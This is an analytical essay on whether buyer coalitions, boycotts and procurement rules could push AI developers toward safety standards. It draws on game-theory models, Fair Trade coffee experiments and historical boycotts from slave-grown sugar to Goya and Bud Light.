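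Persuading one large firm to join may be enough to bring in the others. If there were five small airlines and one large one, and the large one handled enough bags to endanger the others as much as five small airlines would, the small ones would all join once it did. A government that wanted the standard could then concentrate on the large airline.

When buyers undercut each other, a growing coalition doesn't necessarily become more attractive to join, so it may not tip. Each new member leaves one fewer outside rival to undercut the others, but it also gives the remaining outsiders one more firm to undercut. Suppose there are ten firms in a market, and each outside firm takes clients worth 0.6 from each member. A firm that joins loses clients to every rival still outside and stops taking clients from every rival already inside. Its total loss is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, however many firms have already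 joined.

Tipping is more plausible when members share a fixed cost. Suppose it costs $18 million a year to provide a safe version of a model, shared equally by the firms that buy it, and each firm gains $4 million in contracts from clients who insist on it. A firm would not join as the fourth member, because its share would be $4.5 million, but it would join as the fifth, when its share would be $3.6 million. Each later member would lower everyone's share further. The first four lose money until a fifth joins, so they need some reason to go first, such as a procurement rule.

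### Boycotts as a waiting game

Once a coalition has formed, it still has to outlast the producer. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a boycott as a *war of attrition*, in which both sides lose money until one gives up. Meeting the standard permanently costs the firm c a year and gives the activists or buyers a benefit of b a year. During a boycott, the firm loses h a year and the boycotters lose e. The boycott can't pressure the firm into complying unless h is greater than c.

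If both sides are willing to wait, each must be giving up just often enough to keep the other guessing. Leaving aside any reputation the firm recovers when a boycott ends, the yearly rates are

firm gives in: r · e/b

boycotters give up: r · (h − c)/c

where r is the interest rate. Suppose r is 10%, the boycott costs its members $20 million a year, and success would be worth $20 million a year to them. The standard would cost the firm $4 million a year, and the boycott costs it $8 million. Each side then gives up at a rate of 10% a year. The boycott lasts five years on average and succeeds half the time.

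If the boycotters value success at $40 million a year, their chance of success falls to a third. The greater prize would make them continue the boycott forever unless the firm became less likely to give in, so in equilibrium the firm becomes less likely to do so. Their chance also falls to a third if the boycott costs the firm $12 million a year instead of $8 million. These results hold only when both sides are unsure who will give up first, and they don't imply that campaigners should care less or do less damage.

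The model has two other equilibria. In one, everyone expects the boycotters never to quit, so the firm gives in at once. In the other, everyone expects the firm never to give in, so the boycotters quit at once. Egorov and Harstad attribute the long, often unsuccessful boycotts to the activists' inability to commit to continuing. A procurement rule that officials can't easily suspend may provide that commitment, which would give it an advantage over a voluntary boycott even if both took the same amount of business from the firm.

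A group that expects a long contest also has little reason to start one, because on average it gains nothing from it. In the basic model, the group therefore boycotts only if the announcement itself brings some benefit, such as publicity or new supporters. That might explain why campaigners sometimes call boycotts that seem unlikely to succeed.

Egorov and Harstad then add a regulator, who can impose the standard but would rather the firm adopted it voluntarily. Regulation costs the firm an extra k a year and the regulator an extra q. The firm now complies just often enough to keep the regulator willing to wait, and the regulator acts just often enough to keep the firm willing to comply. Suppose the interest rate is still 10%, the standard is worth $10 million a year to the regulator, and c and k are both $4 million. If q is $2 million, the firm complies at a rate of 40% a year and the regulator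 acts at a rate of 10%, so one case in five ends in regulation. If q rises to $5 million, the regulator is more willing to wait, so the firm's rate falls to 10% and half of all cases end in regulation.

The regulator's presence reverses several results. Without one, a firm adopts the standard to prevent or end a boycott, and having the option to adopt it helps the activists and hurts the firm. With an active regulator, the firm adopts the standard to forestall regulation, and the option helps the firm because the regulator would otherwise act immediately. A boycott then makes regulation more likely, but no longer makes the firm more likely to comply. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé. Years of boycotts over infant formula failed to change the company, but India effectively banned its formula promotions in 2003.

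By this reasoning, AI buyers in a country with an active regulator should judge a boycott partly by whether rules arrive sooner. If they look only at whether the developer gives in, they may dismiss a boycott that worked. The regulator may also weaken the boycott, since activists in the model are slower to start one and quicker to give up.

But the firm in this model has no rivals, and the activists act as one person, so nobody cheats on the boycott or undercuts its members. Leakage reduces the firm's loss, h, and if h falls below c, the firm can wait out the boycott.

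### AI users in game models

Since 2024, The Anh Han and colleagues have built several models of AI development in which users decide whom to trust. The models use *evolutionary game theory*, in which people copy strategies that are working well for others instead of calculating the best one.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators. A developer earns 4 from a sale. Safety work costs it 0.5, and a regulator that does its job fines it 1.5 for skipping that work. Regulators earn 4 when users adopt AI, but regulating properly costs them money. If users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, regulators don't spend that money, and developers skip the safety work.

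The outcome improves if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a regulator that neglects its work then loses its income. When regulating costs 0.5, this conditional adoption leads to safe development and widespread use. When regulating costs 5, which is more than regulators earn from adoption, conditional adoption fails. Users who follow it can then adopt less AI than users who ignore the regulator's reputation, even where unsafe AI would still have benefited them.

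In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let users inspect the developer themselves over ten rounds. A developer again earns 4 per round and pays 0.5 for safety, but the fine for skipping it is only 0.1. A user who checks stops buying after one unsafe round, so an unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round from that user, compared with 3.9 from a user who never checks. A safe developer averages 3.5 from either. A developer therefore earns more by being safe if more than about 11% of users check and the rest always buy.

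This is encouraging for a small coalition, but it depends on safety being cheap. If safety cost 2 per round instead of 0.5, the required share would be about 54%. In the model, the developer also can't sell a safe version to the users who check and an unsafe one to everybody else.

Checking creates a shared benefit of the kind Olson described. Once developers are safe, a user who never checks gets the same protection without the expense, so people stop checking. In one simulation by Bashir and colleagues, developers stayed safe when checking cost little. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting AI. In another simulation, where users and developers learned by trial and error and kept trying different strategies, safe development survived higher checking costs but collapsed at a cost of 2. Bashir and colleagues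 conclude that lasting safety requires both affordable checking and fines larger than the cost of safety.

Accurate journalism could make checking easier. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models users who follow commentators' advice about which systems to adopt. If the commentators always investigate developers honestly, unsafe developers sell nothing, even without a regulator. When commentators must pay for their own investigations, they investigate only if their reputations depend enough on being right. Certifiers need a similar incentive to investigate properly.

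These models omit much of what makes undercutting a problem. Users can accept or refuse AI but can't switch to a cheaper developer, and unsafe AI harms the user rather than other people. Alalawi and colleagues say future models should add, among other things, a choice between systems and the race between developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats that race as a real pressure on safety testing.

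*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closer to the business market. Firms buy access to a model, negotiate the fee with its provider and bear the costs of safety failures. The provider isn't liable for accidents and suffers no reputational loss, so it benefits from spending on safety only through the fees. Buyers have some influence even without a boycott, because a safer model is worth more to them. But that influence doesn't extend to harm that falls on third parties.

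*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users choosing between two competing AI agents. One seeks its users' approval and passes harm on to the community. The other tries to minimise harm, but is slower and sometimes refuses requests. Users can recognise disappointing results and talk to each other about them, and the community remembers the harm. Under certain assumptions about how readily people listen to others, there is a critical level of adoption for the safer agent. Below that level, users drift back to the approval-seeking agent, and above it, the safer agent very probably takes over completely.

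The community also has to reach that level before it runs out of shared resources, such as patience or computing power, and a larger community may take too long. Lewis-Sandy adds that the community can't reverse the takeover, even if the winning agent's idea of harm differs from the community's. The model is purely theoretical, and its two agents don't compete on price. It supports the idea that a coalition could tip a market towards safer AI, but not the idea that it could do so against a much cheaper rival.

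## Experiments on whether buyers pay more to avoid harm to others

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a boycott starts only if some buyers put enough weight on strangers' welfare. An experiment can set a lower limit on that weight. If a shopper pays $2 extra for a product and believes that her purchase spares a stranger a $10 loss, she values a stranger's dollar at 20 cents or more.

### Laboratory markets

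In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a small market in which participants acted as firms, consumers or third parties, who neither bought nor sold. A firm could make its product cheaply, which cost a third party money, or use a more expensive method that reduced the loss. A firm using the cheap method could undercut the others, so one would expect competition to favour it.

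In the first study, run in Switzerland, many firms kept making the responsible product despite competition, and many consumers kept paying more for it. This was still broadly true when Bartling and colleagues increased competition between sellers or gave consumers less information. But consumers treated the absence of harm much like any other attractive feature, buying it at some prices and not at others.

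A second study compared Switzerland with China. Participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others in decisions outside a market, but harmful production was clearly more common in the Chinese markets. So a coalition can't safely predict what outside buyers will do from the values they express elsewhere. In both countries, consumers also showed less concern for others than people making a comparable choice on their own. This is a reason to discount surveys, which usually question people individually and outside any market.

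Tyran and Engelmann (2005), in *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, studied boycotts in laboratory retail markets. When sellers' costs rose, prices jumped, and consumers often refused to buy. The boycotts didn't hold prices down, even when the researchers removed the problem of getting consumers to act together. They left consumers no better off and made the market less efficient, because buyers and sellers missed trades that would have benefited both. Tyran and Engelmann conclude that people apparently boycotted to punish firms for price increases that seemed unfair.

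These consumers were protesting about their own prices, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much people will give up for strangers. But it does show that people will join a boycott that costs them money and gains them nothing, and that a boycott can fail for reasons other than free-riding. Like those sellers, an AI developer facing a safety boycott would have to accept a lower profit to satisfy its critics, and it might refuse even if the boycotters were completely united.

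### Fair Trade coffee at the same price and a higher one

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments run in 26 stores of a large American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which customers bought loose from bins. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits forced and child labour, so it mainly benefits people the shopper will never meet.

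In the first experiment, prices stayed the same. Half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the two bins for four weeks, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. The brand label controlled for the attention that any new sign on a bin might attract. Sales of the two coffees together were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

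In the second experiment, stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 for four weeks and put up a sign telling customers that the extra money supported Fair Trade. In the comparison weeks, the coffees sold at their usual prices with a sign that said only to support Fair Trade. The two coffees reacted very differently:

| Coffee | Effect of the label at the same price | Effect of a $1 price rise | Price elasticity |
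|---|---|---|---|
| French roast, $11.99 | +8% | +2% | 0.28 |
| Blend, $10.99 | +13% | −30% | −3.32 |

For the blend, a 9% price rise reduced sales by about 30%, which gives an elasticity of roughly −3.3.

The French roast estimate is imprecise. Its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.55 to 2.12, so the price rise could have reduced sales by about 13% or increased them by about 18%. To see how customers respond to price changes without a Fair Trade message, Hainmueller and colleagues looked at the chain's ordinary discounts over the previous two years and found elasticities of around −4. With that elasticity, French roast would have lost about a third of its sales. Even a 13% loss is much smaller, so the ethical message probably persuaded French roast buyers to accept a higher price. Some customers may have stocked up during the discounts, which would exaggerate the contrast, but the researchers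 think this effect was small.

Blend buyers reacted to the price rise about as strongly as they would have without the message. They cared somewhat about Fair Trade, since they bought more when the label didn't raise the price. But if a label increases sales by 13% and an extra dollar a pound reduces them by 30%, a price rise of around 40 cents a pound, less than 4% of the price, would cancel the label's benefit.

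The price rise also made the blend more expensive than a Colombian coffee, the only other loose coffee that had been priced at $10.99. Sales of the Colombian coffee, which stayed at that price, rose by about 16%, although this estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. Customers who choose the cheapest product are the easiest for a non-adopter to win by undercutting, and in these stores a one-dollar gap was enough to lose many of them.

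Based on the chain's average weekly sales, the extra dollar would bring each store about $22 more a week from the French roast and about $23 less from the blend. The retailer would therefore do better to charge the premium only on the French roast. A product-level standard allows this selective pricing.

The label's effect at equal prices is also weaker evidence of a change in production than it looks. Sales of a similar but unlabelled French roast fell by about 9% while the Fair Trade label was displayed, and total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance. The chain was already buying both certified coffees before the experiment, so the label mainly helped customers identify them. If the extra certified beans came from farms that already met the standard and would otherwise have sold them as certified to somebody else, the label changed only who bought them.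 Four weeks of store sales can't show whether any farm joined the scheme.

Surveys had suggested much stronger support. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents extra per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar. Unlike the blend result, the French roast result is consistent with those answers. American sales of Fair Trade goods were less than $5 per person in 2011.

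*Consumer Preferences for Fair Trade Foods* (2008) is even less encouraging. It used auctions to measure what people would pay for food produced under stricter labour and environmental standards, and found that at least half the participants wouldn't pay extra. A committed minority, like the French roast buyers, may still do so, but this result is a poor basis for expecting most of a market to refuse a cheaper product voluntarily.

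### What AI users say they would pay

We know of no experiment in which people or firms spent their own money on a safer or independently audited AI model when they could have bought a cheaper one. The closest studies deal with privacy, which mainly protects the buyer, or with trust in AI generally.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Respondents made six choices, each time picking one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans review the user's conversations, whether the developer trains its model on them, and whether the answers contain sponsored content.

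Zou estimated how much each feature affected people's choices and converted the effects into dollars:

monthly value of a feature = effect of the feature on choice / effect of one extra dollar on choice

A guarantee that no human would read the conversations made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while an extra dollar a month made them about 1 point less likely. Zou therefore estimates that the guarantee was worth $11.20 a month, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

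Those sums are large next to a $20 subscription, but respondents didn't have to pay them. Zou also left out the cases where people chose neither plan, so the values describe people who would buy a plan. More than 80% of the same respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Part of the reason may be that about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations.

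If only 18% have paid to protect themselves, probably not many more would pay to protect strangers. Most users also have no subscription to cancel. In Zou's sample, 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users had a paid plan, including plans provided by an employer or school. Users who pay nothing can still deprive a company of attention and data by leaving, but a safer competitor gets no extra money from them unless they start paying.

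*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment that went beyond hypothetical questions by having people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, so people were generally willing to cover the full expected cost of a leak. Those who used the personalised service bid more than the optimum. However, the label removed all risk, which a real certificate can't do. Participants were also insuring themselves, so their bids don't measure what they would pay to reduce somebody else's risk.

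*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, used a bidding method that could fill this gap. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide bought the subscription at that cost, and the others didn't buy it. Someone who bid $8 for an assistant that cost $3 to provide would pay $3. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, people have no reason to bid less or more than the subscription is worth to them.

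To measure how much buyers would pay to protect others, researchers would have to offer two AI subscriptions that work equally well for the user and differ only in a protection for outsiders, such as how securely the developer stores its model. If the safer model also gave better answers, buyers could bid more for it entirely out of self-interest.

The link between trust and payment is hard to interpret for the same reason. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for such a service. A one-unit increase in trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of naming a monthly payment above zero, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Among people who would pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. If trust makes people more willing to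 pay, an adopter that increases trust in AI might gain customers without being able to charge each of them more. Since the question was about trust in AI generally, non-adopters might gain customers too.

Some safety measures may even make a model less attractive. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mostly from online technology communities, and found that false answers and content filtering were the most common frustrations. A Fair Trade label doesn't change how coffee tastes, but an AI model that refuses more requests is a worse product for some users. A developer with looser filters could win those users without cutting its price.

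Changing supplier also seems easy for this group. Of 170 active users in the survey, 82% used at least two AI models, and users rated Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek about equally. People in Zou's more representative sample were less flexible. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. Easy switching helps a boycott start, because people lose little by joining. It also helps an unsafe developer undercut its rivals, because customers who left can return just as easily if its prices fall.

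### From shoppers to firms

Someone who pays extra for coffee normally loses only the money, but a business that pays extra for a safer model may also lose customers. The contract-review firm from earlier spends $100 per client, including $30 for access to a model. If the safer model costs 8% more, as the French roast did, the firm's costs rise by $2.40 per client. Suppose the firm passes this on in full and its clients react to price as coffee drinkers do. If the clients don't know why the price went up, the elasticity of around −4 from the chain's ordinary discounts is the best guide, and the firm loses nearly 10% of its business. If the firm explains the increase and its clients resemble the French roast buyers, it may lose hardly anyone.

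These figures come from coffee drinkers, so they give only a rough sense of scale for legal clients. But the calculation suggests that a firm should tell its clients which model it uses and why, and that the clients' willingness to pay matters more than the firm's own. None of the AI studies above measures the willingness to pay of firms or their clients, because they all question individual users.

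The price gap may also be far larger than any that anyone has tested. In the earlier example, a rival that buys its model at half the price has costs of $85, so the coalition member has to charge about 18% more just to cover its own costs. In the coffee experiment, a price increase half that size cut the blend's sales by almost a third. The French roast buyers stayed loyal, but they might not at 18%, since the stores never raised its price by more than 8%.

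Shoppers in the coffee experiment could also rely on an established label whose certifier inspects farms and traces the beans. If AI buyers trust their certifier less than those shoppers trusted the coffee label, the coffee results probably overstate how much extra AI buyers would pay.

Both the Swiss markets and the grocery stores offer evidence that a responsible product can survive next to a cheaper one, but the cheaper product survived too. A Fair Trade farmer benefits even if the next farm stays outside the scheme, whereas a safe AI model offers little protection from a catastrophe caused by an unsafe one that other customers still fund.

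## Consumer boycotts: historical campaigns and sales data

In a four-week store test, some grocery shoppers kept buying Fair Trade coffee when it cost a dollar more. Boycotters, by contrast, have to refuse a product for months or years while everyone else can still buy it. Campaigners have organised boycotts for more than two centuries. In several famous cases the practice they opposed ended, though usually for more than one reason.

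### Slave-grown sugar and the free-produce shops

In April 1791 the British House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade. Later that year the pamphleteer William Fox called on the public to give up West Indian sugar and rum, and campaigners hoped this would push Parliament to act. Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by abstaining for 21 months. He assumed that production would fall by a pound for every pound a family gave up. With the elasticities from the earlier single-household example, other buyers would take a third of that sugar, so the family would have to abstain for more than 31 months for the same effect.

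Thomas Clarkson, who toured Britain for the abolitionists, estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar, or about 3% of the population. Later accounts describe sales falling by a third or more, which so few people could hardly have caused. In August 1791, enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that grew more sugar than any other, and prices jumped. Some British households must have bought less because sugar had become expensive. British planters also gained customers on the Continent, where buyers could no longer get enough from Saint-Domingue.

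The Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and the sugar boycott faded after war with France began in 1793. When abolitionists revived the boycott in the 1820s, grocers offered East Indian sugar as an alternative. Parliament taxed it ten shillings per hundredweight more than slave-grown West Indian sugar, so buyers who stayed out of the boycott paid less.

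Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833. By then it had received thousands of petitions, voters had elected a reformed House of Commons, and an uprising in Jamaica had alarmed the government. The boycott of slave-grown sugar gave many women, who couldn't vote, a way to take part, and it probably helped build the movement, but there is little sign that it made the sugar unprofitable.

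From the 1820s, Quakers and Black abolitionists in the United States opened shops that sold only "free produce", meaning goods made without slave labour. The shops never attracted more than a small following. Free-labour cotton was scarce, expensive and often of poor quality, while any other shop sold slave-grown cotton. Most of the South's cotton went abroad, mainly to British mills, so planters would have kept most of their market even if every household in the northern states had joined the boycott. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison supported the shops at first but later dismissed them as a distraction. A few shops survived until the Civil War ended slavery.

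### The White Label

In 1899 the newly founded National Consumers' League introduced a White Label for women's and children's cotton underwear. A manufacturer could use it only if the factory obeyed state labour law, made everything on its own premises, employed nobody under sixteen and required no overtime. The premises rule targeted sweatshops, since manufacturers sent much of the cheapest sewing to workers in crowded tenement flats. Florence Kelley, who ran the League, had been the chief factory inspector of Illinois.

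Several dozen manufacturers eventually used the label. The share of shoppers who insisted on it is unknown. Unlabelled underwear stayed on sale, and its makers could save money by employing children and home workers and imposing long hours. The League reduced this disadvantage for labelled manufacturers by choosing a trade in which much of the work had already moved into factories, and by setting no minimum wage. Both choices kept compliance costs low, but some labelled factories may have changed very little as a result. Shoppers who switched to those factories mostly moved their purchases between producers without improving working conditions.

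The League dropped the label in 1918. Garment unions had objected that it could appear on clothes from factories with low pay and no union, and they promoted their own labels. The League was also relying more on legislation. In 1908 its research helped persuade the Supreme Court, in *Muller v. Oregon*, to uphold a legal limit on women's working hours. Such laws also bind manufacturers who would otherwise undercut those using the label, so the League needed the label less. The label campaign helped the push for legislation by teaching thousands of middle-class women about factory conditions, though unions and other reformers were pressing for the same laws.

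### The Montgomery bus boycott

Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped using the city's buses on 5 December 1955, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. They made up about three quarters of all passengers, and roughly 90% or more of them stayed away. Their leaders at first asked for courteous treatment, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and a seating rule under which nobody would have to give up a seat, but not for full desegregation.

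No rival bus company offered the Montgomery boycotters a lower fare. They walked, shared taxis or used a car pool of about 300 vehicles, which donors around the country helped to fund. White passengers had no reason to ride more because seats were empty, so they made up for almost none of the lost sales. The company cut routes and raised its fare from 10 to 15 cents.

In April 1956 Montgomery's bus company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation. The boycott was only part of the reason. The Supreme Court had just issued an order that many newspapers misread as a ban on segregated buses, and bus companies in other southern cities gave their drivers the same instruction. Montgomery's officials then obtained a state court order requiring the company to keep segregating passengers, although it was by then willing to stop.

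Four Black women had meanwhile sued the city in federal court in *Browder v. Gayle*. On 13 November 1956 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in their favour, and on the same day a local judge banned the car pool, the boycotters' main means of transport. The boycott ended in December, when the Supreme Court's order reached the city. Without that order, the boycotters would have faced a second winter with no car pool. The boycott raised money and attention for the wider struggle, but the judges applied the reasoning of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, and might well have reached the same decision had there been no boycott.

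### Dolphin-safe tuna

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Fishing crews caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets, and many dolphins drowned. In 1988 the biologist Sam LaBudde released film he had secretly shot on a tuna boat, and Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, led calls for a boycott until canners refused fish caught this way. On 12 April 1990 Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand, agreed to refuse it. Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea followed almost at once. The three companies sold about 70% of the canned tuna in the United States.

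Nobody has a good count of how many shoppers had stopped buying tuna. The canners could comply fairly cheaply, because much of their fish already came from the western Pacific, where tuna rarely swim with dolphins. They also had reason to expect new rules. Congress was considering a labelling bill, which it passed later that year, and American law already required a ban on tuna imports from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. After a lawsuit by Earth Island Institute, the government began enforcing that ban against Mexico. This kept much of the cheaper fish out of American shops, where it could have undercut the three canners.

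Mexican and other crews kept netting dolphins and sold the tuna elsewhere. But dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific fell from about 97,000 in 1989 to under 4,000 in 1993, according to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which oversees the fishery. Crews still set their nets around dolphins thousands of times a year, but they became much better at releasing them. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to limit the number of dolphins each boat could kill and to put observers on board. Losing the American market gave them a reason to agree, but much of the improvement came on boats that sold to outside buyers, and the canners' promise didn't cover those sales.

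Some boats stopped following dolphins and fished around floating logs and rafts instead, where they caught more sharks, turtles and young tuna. Part of the reduction in harm to dolphins therefore came from a change that increased harm to other animals.

### French wine in 2003

For more recent boycotts, researchers can use checkout records. In early 2003, American commentators and politicians called for a boycott of French goods because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. The boycott had little chance of achieving its aim, since French winemakers had no control over French foreign policy, but it's useful for testing how many shoppers respond to such a call and for how long.

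Chavis and Leslie (2009) compared weekly supermarket sales of French wine with sales of wine from other regions in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego from December 2001 to November 2003. They measured the strength of the boycott call by counting newspaper reports about it. They estimate that the boycott reduced French wine sales by 13% over six months. The effect peaked at 27% about nine weeks after the first reports and had fallen below 5% after six months. They found no significant effect eight months after the Iraq war began.

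Shoppers gave up little by boycotting French wine, since they could buy a Californian or Italian bottle at a similar price. The cheapest and the most expensive French wines lost the most sales. Chavis and Leslie suspect that people who buy cheap wine don't much mind where it comes from, and that expensive bottles are often gifts, which let the buyer make a political point in public.

Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, responded to an earlier version of this research and found no boycott effect at all. They had sales of nearly 4,700 brands across the United States, in 22 four-week periods ending in May 2003. French wine's share of revenue averaged 3.11% in the four periods before the boycott and 2.55% during it. But Americans always buy more French wine around Christmas and New Year, and French wine had been losing ground for some time.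 The basic equation allows for both:

French share = α + β₁ · boycott + β₂ · holiday + β₃ · time

Here boycott is 1 during the boycott and 0 otherwise, holiday is 1 from November to January and 0 otherwise, and time counts the periods. β₁ is the effect of the boycott. Without the holiday and time terms, β₁ also includes the usual drop after the holidays and the long decline. The effect disappears when both terms are included, and also when Ashenfelter and colleagues follow each brand separately.

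A temporary loss of around a tenth seems plausible, but the two studies don't rule out zero. Chavis and Leslie compared the same eight weeks in 2002 and 2003, which removes the holiday problem, and still found a drop of 8.4%, though part of that could be the long decline. Their 13% estimate comes from a week-by-week model that also allows for holidays, and Ashenfelter and colleagues did not test that model. The boycott period Ashenfelter and colleagues used starts on 27 January, more than two weeks before the first newspaper report they found. It also falls at the very end of their data, so their result depends on assuming that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line.

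Even a sales loss as large as the higher estimate might not persuade a producer to comply. For the earlier AI developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue and a 50% margin, losing 13% of sales for six months would cost $325 million once, while meeting the standard would cost $400 million every year. A developer that expects customers to return will probably wait. If the loss lasted indefinitely, it would cost $650 million a year, and the developer should comply.

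Ashenfelter and colleagues contrast the American case with Denmark in 1995, when France announced nuclear tests in the South Pacific. All the Danish political parties signed a protest letter, and a major retail chain stopped selling French products. Bentzen and Smith, who studied wine sales there, found that sales of French wine fell even after allowing for seasons and a long-term decline. The effects may have lasted until 1998, though price changes may explain some of the fall. Hardly anyone in Denmark opposed the protest, and customers of shops that had removed French wine didn't have to decide whether to boycott it.

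### Customers who buy in protest

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of Latin food, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy Goya products. *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to measure the combined effect. The boycott got far more attention than the buycott in the press and on social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

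Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes records from 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020. In the first two weeks of the boycott, 16.9% of Goya buyers were first-time customers. Sales in heavily Republican counties rose by 56.4%. SciTechDaily reported that the researchers found a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties, which lasted up to eight weeks, but that Latino customers, the most valuable to the company, did not cut back.

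Only existing customers can boycott a product, but anyone can start buying it. About 7% of American households bought Goya regularly. If 1% of the other households started buying as much as a regular customer, they would offset the loss of 13% of the regular customers. Loyalty also protected the company, because some of its products, such as its adobo seasoning, have no close substitute.

In January 2022 the musician Neil Young withdrew his songs from the streaming service Spotify because it hosted a podcast that he accused of spreading false information about COVID-19, and many people announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. In *Rejoinder*, the same researchers (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used card payments by 1.56 million Americans to compare the eight weeks after the controversy with Spotify's earlier growth and the usual seasonal pattern. They found no measurable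 effect on subscriber numbers or revenue, and this time there was no organised buycott that could have offset cancellations.

Spotify subscribers who left would have lost their playlists and recommendations. Someone who pays for an AI assistant may hesitate for similar reasons if it has learned their preferences. The Spotify data covered only paying customers, so the study could have missed people who used the free service less. That would be a serious omission for ChatGPT, because most of its users don't pay. Liaukonytė and colleagues conclude that the volume of online protest is a poor guide to sales, which is a reason for caution about the pledge counts in the 2026 ChatGPT boycott.

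Two studies of many companies help explain why total sales often change so little. Danye Wang used foot traffic and card records for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and concluded that consumer pressure rarely succeeds, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Individual customers may still react strongly. Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, examined 117 cases in which companies took a public position on a divisive issue. They used data from a payment card company that handles about a fifth of American consumer spending, and inferred people's views from donations to political groups and charities. They estimated what would have happened otherwise using spending at thousands of other firms.

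After widely known events, donors who agreed with the company spent 19% more there over the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 11% less. The differences shrank but were still visible a year later. If all customers reacted like these donors, a company would gain revenue whenever supporters made up more than about 37% of its sales, because 0.37 × 19 roughly equals 0.63 × 11. Conway and Boxell find that revenue rose on average, by about 3% in the first month for an event that a quarter of consumers had heard of. BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026) summarises a newer version of the study, which covers 116 events.

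These companies had mostly chosen positions that their own customers shared, so the average is weak evidence about a company whose customers are angry with it. Bud Light became such a company in 2023, after conservatives objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer. Its sales fell by more than a quarter and stayed low for months. Two things helped the boycott. Drinkers could switch to an almost identical beer at the same price, and people often drink beer in company, where others can see the brand. Buyers boycotting over AI safety would not have such an easy substitute if the safer model were slower or more expensive. Their boycott could also provoke a buycott if people came to see AI safety as one political party's cause.

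### Share prices and South Africa

In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners pressed American companies to leave South Africa, and universities and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that stayed. About 150 educational institutions had sold shares by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested whether the campaign reduced the companies' value. It used an event study, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. It found that new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own decisions to leave had little discernible effect on share prices.

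One reason is that South Africa was a small part of these companies' business. If a company earned 1% of its profits there and lost all of that profit, its shares should fall by about 1%, which is no more than they might move on an ordinary day. Teoh and colleagues also suggest that shares mainly passed from socially responsible investors to indifferent ones. This change of ownership left the companies' assets unchanged.

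A later study of the campaign against companies operating in Sudan suggests the opposite. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work?*, which follows the campaign up to 2012, associates stronger pressure with lower share prices and fewer shareholders, and also finds some effects on what the companies did in Sudan. But campaigners may have pressed hardest on companies that were already in trouble, which would produce the same association with share prices.

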